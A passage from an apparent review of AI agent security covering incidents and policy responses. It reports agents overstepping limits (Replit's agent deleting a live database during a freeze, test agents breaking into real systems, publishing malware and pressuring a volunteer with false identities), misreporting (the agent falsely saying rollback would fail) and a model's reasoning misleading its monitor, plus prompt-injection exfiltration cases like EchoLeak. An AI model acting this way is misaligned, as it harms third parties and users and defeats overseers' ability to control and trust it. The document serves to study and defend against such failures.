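Chen and colleagues tested their design on ordinary tasks and attacks. They report that it limits total token use, reduces the effect of the attacks and preserves performance on ordinary tasks, as long as the controlling software is secure. They don't guarantee that recovery will succeed. An attacker who can no longer drive up token use without limit might still exhaust the recovery budget and leave invoices unpaid, so someone at the firm has to be able to finish the work by hand.

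## Incidents and observations from agents in use

Researchers chose the attacks and faults in those experiments, while reports from agents in use cover unplanned failures in products that handle real data. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and it often shows which safeguards failed and how long the repair took. Published cases can't show how often such failures happen, because a case becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to publish it.

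### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this a zero-click flaw, because the victim didn't have to open a link or approve anything. When an employee asked an ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, instructions hidden in the email caused Copilot to send internal data to the attacker's server without mentioning the email in its answer.

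Three safeguards failed in turn: a filter for hostile instructions, a filter for outgoing links, and a restriction on which websites Copilot's window could contact. The underlying weakness was that Copilot put a stranger's email into the same context as confidential files.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The fix protected every customer at once, but for about four months they had been using a product with a serious flaw they couldn't have known about.

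Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in commercial use. The theft was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high).

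The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no evidence of victims. But an attack would have sent the data out from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing. When an agent runs on a provider's servers, a lack of known victims is weak evidence that no one was attacked, unless the provider has searched its own logs.

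Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text so that the model treats it as having no authority. This resembles Spotlighting, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro little protection against adaptive attackers. They also propose controlling access based on where data came from. This is closer to FIDES and should hold up better, provided that software, rather than the model, enforces the rule.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

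The next failure involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that writes and runs programs. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes.

The freeze evidently depended on the agent obeying it. SaaStr adds that development and production shared one database, and that planning with the agent put live code at risk. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. A recovery test that measures only whether the data can be restored would miss this problem, because a user may give up on a working backup if the agent says there isn't one.

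Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode. According to its documentation, Replit no longer lets the agent modify the production database. However, when the user publishes a new version, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, carry over to production. A mistaken deletion could therefore still reach live data if the user publishes without checking.

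The agent's explanation that it had panicked, which press coverage emphasized, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The deletion is better established because Masad confirmed it publicly.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists the case on its *SaaStr* page. The case became known because Lemkin described it on social media, but the owner of a small firm who lost a year of the office assistant's notes in the same way might tell nobody.

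### Recommendations planted in memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Unlike EchoLeak, these attempts came from real businesses with a commercial motive. When an attempt works, the assistant has failed to separate an outsider's advertising from its user's preferences.

A planted entry in the office assistant's notes might name one paper supplier as the firm's preferred one. The firm might then pay slightly too much for every order, but no money would go missing and the owner would see only a reasonable suggestion. Source labels like those in Motwani's experiment would at least show the owner that the supplier had written the entry.

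Counting planted instructions shows how often companies try to influence assistants, but not how often assistants comply. The two rates can differ widely, since in laboratory tests OpenClaw stored many planted instructions that it never used. Web searches for hidden instructions aimed at agents have the same limitation. They also don't cover private email, where the office assistant would encounter most of its hostile text.

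Developers could fill part of this gap by publishing their own test results. The AI Agent Index, which collects public information about agent products, found that most developers disclose little about safety testing. Some may have run thorough tests without publishing the results, but a buyer can't tell them from developers who ran none.

### Agents under test that acted on real systems

The best records of agents causing trouble outside their task come from security tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers often switch off the usual safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real outside systems.

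OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations across six of 141,006 test runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most damaging case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed in the hour or so it was available.

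On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident from its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

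AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's first report covered incidents going back to April, which nobody noticed until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

These disclosures include the total number of runs, which most incident reports lack. But the proportion of runs with an incident depends heavily on which runs the investigators count.

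| Records searched | Runs with reported incidents | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise | 10 of 122 | 12 |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 23,500 |
| Anthropic's later, wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 69 million |

AISI counted a broader range of actions and looked only at a difficult exercise with open internet access. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to outside systems, and its wider search included training records and tests unrelated to security. None of the three figures is an estimate of how often an office assistant would do anything similar.

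Even within AISI's exercise, the runs are hard to treat as a sample. Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten runs, nine of the 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the nine Mythos runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of test records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. The later search of 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked third parties during its own tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers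 at AI companies think hundreds or thousands of similar cases may have occurred that summer. Their estimate is a guess, but METR's result doesn't contradict it, because METR searched only its own tests.

### Why the agents did it

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, as the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

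Evidence for the new explanation came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing the information available to it. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so they could behave differently on real systems.

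AISI attributes more of the agents' behaviour to the exercise itself. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed. AISI also never told the agents not to deceive people, because it assumed their safety training made this unnecessary.

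Anthropic tested its current defences on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. The office assistant's explanations could similarly mislead an owner who relied on them to check its payments.

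### Tests that need containing

A test environment therefore carries a risk of its own. Testers remove safeguards to learn what an agent can do, so they depend on the environment to contain it. But a heavily restricted environment is less realistic and may give misleading results.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had internet access by accident, while AISI had granted access on purpose. Checking the configuration would have prevented the first problem but not the second. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

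Smaller tests need similar care. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the invented target had the same name as a real company. If the small firm tests its assistant with a fake invoice, it should use a simulated bank and make sure the invented supplier's email address and account number don't belong to anyone.

Incidents can also lead to better tests. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one to its pre-release checks. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI observed this only in simulations, where testers can compare models under the same conditions without putting outsiders at risk.

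### Ten practices for incidents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It sets out ten practices in five stages. The last column of the table gives a related example from the summer's incidents.

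| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and the organisation | Anthropic's instructions never said which systems were off limits |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | A model's reasoning misled a monitor |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity | AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm |
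| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | AISI tightened its rules on internet access |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly | Anthropic was still trying to reach one victim when it published |

The technical controls include least privilege, clear instructions about the limits of a task, and a short list of permitted network connections. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. They also recommend drills, severity scores for incidents, and outside auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR, instead of established security firms.

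The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. The agencies count an action caused by an attacker's hidden instruction as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. The definition seems to include the Replit deletion but not EchoLeak. The practices fill the gap that Anthropic noticed in NIST's earlier guide, where every sample incident began with an attacker. But when money goes missing, a firm with an AI office assistant may not know at first whether the cause was a hidden instruction or a misread invoice, so it needs one plan that covers both until it finds out.

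Australia published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of cyber capabilities, especially where agents can run code or use networks, or where testers have weakened the safeguards. It advises organisations to:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- give it limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke
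- test the emergency shutdown
- use lessons from incidents to improve later tests

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The summer's incidents support this warning, since Claude was told it had no internet access but was still connected. The guidance doesn't cover agents in everyday use, but the six cyber agencies' earlier advice does.

### Who looks after the victims?

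Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the American practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The practices are meant for organisations that train, test or use agents, so it isn't surprising that most concern those organisations' own systems. Only one of the ten, on coordinating with affected parties, is mainly about outsiders. The agencies also recommend a channel for third parties to report problems.

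That channel helps only victims who know that something has happened and whom to contact. The organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and one of the 15 systems that installed the malicious software belonged to a security company. Outsiders also had no say in whether the tests were worth the risk.

A duty to notify victims would help only if the developer noticed the intrusion. If a developer's test agent broke into the small firm's email, the owner probably wouldn't find out unless the developer searched its records, recognised the firm and got in touch. The developer could do that much sooner if it kept complete network logs and searched them after every test. Even then, the firm might have to pay for its own investigation and repairs unless the developer agreed to cover them or a court ordered it to.

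## What experts and governments say should be studied

In January 2026, before that summer's incidents, NIST asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents. Consultations like this and expert workshops are evidence of what informed people believe. Participants can raise problems that no benchmark covers yet, but the results depend on who takes part and how the organisers word the questions.

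### NIST's consultation

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered five topics: threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the environments where agents act, and other matters, including research and the government's role. It concerned only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as by sending a payment. NIST asked about hostile data, backdoors, and models that cause harm without having been tampered with. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents for cyberattacks.

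NIST told respondents to concentrate on nine questions if they were short of time. One of the nine was about rollback, but none was about what researchers should study. The responses are therefore better evidence about threats and defences than about research priorities.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals had commented by the March deadline. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) put the number of substantive comments at over 80.

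Wallsten and Lam list about 70 of those who responded. Most are companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, or trade associations. A few are university research groups, and one is a state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The list has no consumer organisation, insurer or trade union, and no group that mainly represents small firms that buy agents. It is incomplete, but it consists largely of sellers. Trade associations often represent companies that also responded separately, so ten matching responses may reflect fewer than ten independent opinions.

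In May, NIST published its own summary, AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

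Respondents' agreement that security problems could hold back adoption is fairly weak evidence, because NIST had already suggested this in its request and many respondents sell products meant to solve those problems. A survey of firms that considered using agents and decided against it would be more informative.

According to Wallsten and Lam, respondents saw indirect prompt injection as the leading threat. Several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one safeguard that applies fixed rules outside the model. These views fit the experimental evidence but aren't independent of it, because two of the responses cited adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time, which matches the result Nasr and colleagues reported.

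### The dispute over frameworks

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, USTelecom, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, all asked for "overlays" or "profiles", which adapt an existing framework to a particular kind of system. NIST could add these to its AI Risk Management Framework, for example, or to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls.

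The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked NIST to add its advice on agents to existing publications. They argued that voluntary guidance that doesn't favour one technology would help banks meet their legal obligations. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that premature requirements could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. CCIA (2026), another industry association, argued that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making them much more secure. These warnings are better arguments against compulsory rules than against new frameworks, which could also be voluntary.

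TechNet offered aviation as a model because aviation regulators set the required outcome and let manufacturers choose the design. But regulators can set an outcome only if it can be measured, and there is no agreed measure of agent security. TechNet's preferred approach therefore depends on the testing research that R Street wants the government to fund.

Critics of the existing approach think it overlooks some kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, objects to certifying components one at a time. It argues that agents can cause harm together even if each one follows its rules, and that monitoring each agent separately can't detect this. The Box Commons, a little-known group, calls NIST's focus on security "dangerously incomplete" in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), because a technically secure agent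 can still behave harmfully. The group wants NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate field. Its criticism is partly unfair, since NIST had asked about harm from models that nobody has tampered with.

Some supporters of extending the current rules also see gaps in them. Microsoft and Anthropic told NIST that official definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. BSA, a software trade association, said agents are hard to control with fixed rules because their behaviour varies.

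Earlier failures support both sides. The database that Replit's agent deleted would probably have been saved by the ordinary software engineering rule of keeping development separate from live data. But when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested several agents working together, the applicants' details leaked even though each agent had its own protection. An assessor who checked the agents one by one could have approved that system.

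*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper that Singapore produced with the research organisation FAR.AI in October 2025, says that security teams already face more recommendations than they can sort through, and that few of these give step-by-step instructions. It also says the software changes so quickly that a security assessment can be out of date within days. Another general framework would add to the recommendations that teams have to sort through, and reviewing an existing framework once a year would be too slow to keep up with the software.

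NIST has mostly extended its existing guidance, although the new titles can make the documents look unrelated to the old ones. The ten incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide. The US government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026), and on 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its AI framework (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the original's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

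### Priorities from a workshop and from Singapore

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports on the workshop that also produced the proposal for disposable agents. Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences brought together researchers from industry and universities, so most of the people who buy and use agents were not represented. The report warns that its conclusions may not reflect the views of everyone consulted.

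The report organises the work under three aims: protecting agents from outsiders, protecting what users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents. NIST's consultation excluded much of the third aim. Under each aim, the report labels tasks as open problems or as needs for research, engineering or communication. For example, it treats methods for attacking agents in tests as both an open problem and a research need, because few people have the skills and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

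Participants repeatedly asked for a standard testing environment, because researchers can't compare their results without one. An agent's security depends partly on its surroundings, which could be an office network, a phone or a power grid. The report therefore recommends a realistic simulation that testers can configure for different settings and any developer can use or easily reproduce. It notes that realistic models of some systems, such as power grid controls, are difficult or impossible to obtain.

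A shared simulation would also make it easier to test for rare failures. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. If *f* is the highest acceptable failure rate, the number of independent runs without a failure that a tester needs for 95% confidence is about

3 ÷ *f*

Testing for 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 runs, and testing for 99.999% takes 300,000. The owner of the small firm couldn't test the office assistant on that many realistic invoices, but a shared simulated bank could make that many tests possible.

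Success rates depend heavily on the attacker, so standardising only the environment wouldn't make all results comparable. A standard test would also need rules for the attacker and new attacks to replace those that developers have trained against.

The Singapore paper draws on a survey of government agencies and companies. It recommends reproducible tests, shared attack benchmarks and better records of what agents do. It also proposes an "agency risk index", a running estimate of how likely an agent is to take a harmful action and how far the damage could spread. The index would supply the probabilities missing from the published risk models, but someone would first have to collect the data.

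The table compares these priorities with R Street's three requests.

| R Street's request | 2025 workshop | Singapore paper | Responses to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Better attack methods and a standard environment | Reproducible tests and shared benchmarks | Benchmarks for agents (Google) |
| Risk models for agents | A common map of an agent's parts and the attacks on them | A risk index and step-by-step risk tiers | A shared database of AI vulnerabilities (Lockheed Martin, AI Policy Network) |
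| Resilience evaluations | Safe shutdown and ways to restore trust in a compromised agent | Plans and tools for containment and rollback | Tests of reliability (Princeton researchers) |

The priorities overlap a great deal, and all three sources add agent identity, meaning reliable ways to establish which agent is acting and on whose authority. Some of the companies asking NIST for identity standards sell identity products, but the workshop and Singapore made the same request, which suggests that the need is real. If the small firm's assistant received a bill from a supplier's agent, it would need to verify that the agent was acting for the supplier.

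The Singapore paper calls for recovery plans and tools, while the workshop report also raises the question of how to prove that a compromised agent is trustworthy again. Proving this is harder than testing a new agent because the tester must also rule out remaining effects of the attack.

Human approval of agents' actions needs more scrutiny. Wallsten and Lam report that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta want people to oversee consequential actions, with more oversight where the stakes are higher. Docusign gives the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. But most testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command, so researchers still need to learn what kind of checkpoint works.

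### What has started since

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, three weeks before the consultation closed, so the full set of responses can't have shaped its original plan. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on security and identity. NIST also planned sessions starting in April to hear what was holding back adoption in particular industries.

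The programme page for NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) commits the agency to developing security evaluations that would help buyers compare products. The US National Science Foundation is funding work on open-source software, including agent protocols. Neither the announcement nor the programme page gives a budget.

Other parts of NIST have continued related work. In May, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a workshop on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the resulting tasks, which include updating the incident response guide and clarifying the duties of developers, operators and users. These tasks could address the complaint from Microsoft and Anthropic about the definition of an incident. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in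 a series on agent identity and authorisation.

On 9 November, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft classification of attacks and defences. It updates an earlier series, and NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents. The draft sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Testers could use these categories to state their threat models consistently, which would make results easier to compare. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

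These plans cover resilience less than R Street's other two requests. The initiative's page mentions security evaluations but not tests of memory integrity or recovery.

### Who should pay for the research?

Nichols and colleagues doubt that competition will produce enough security. They argue that companies developing ways for agents to communicate have little incentive to put security first, and that competing companies are likely to build incompatible systems. Companies also have little incentive, and no obligation, to report attacks on AI systems to shared databases. If one company develops an excellent test and keeps it private, its competitors' customers remain exposed.

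The case for leaving the work to companies is that they have a commercial incentive to do it and know their products better than a government laboratory would. If security concerns are holding back adoption, as the consultation found, a company that resolves them should win customers. Firms already sell identity checks, monitoring and isolation for agents, and leading developers pay for attack contests and tests of their own models.

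This incentive works best for improvements that customers can see and a company can sell. It is weaker for a shared testing environment, which helps competitors just as much, and for preventing harm to people who aren't customers. Even groups that oppose binding rules see a role for public research. BSA, for example, encouraged NIST to study how to verify an agent's identity and record its permissions.

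Government involvement can also distort the market. Wallsten and Lam point out that courts, government buyers and insurers may treat a voluntary NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care. Smaller firms would then find it harder to afford compliance, and a company whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a giant cloud company. Funding a test anyone can use carries less of this risk than endorsing one company's design.

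The workshop's organisers left open which tasks are critical to security but unlikely to make money. Measuring how well agents recover from corrupted memory may well be one, since a company gains little by publishing how often its own product fails to recover.
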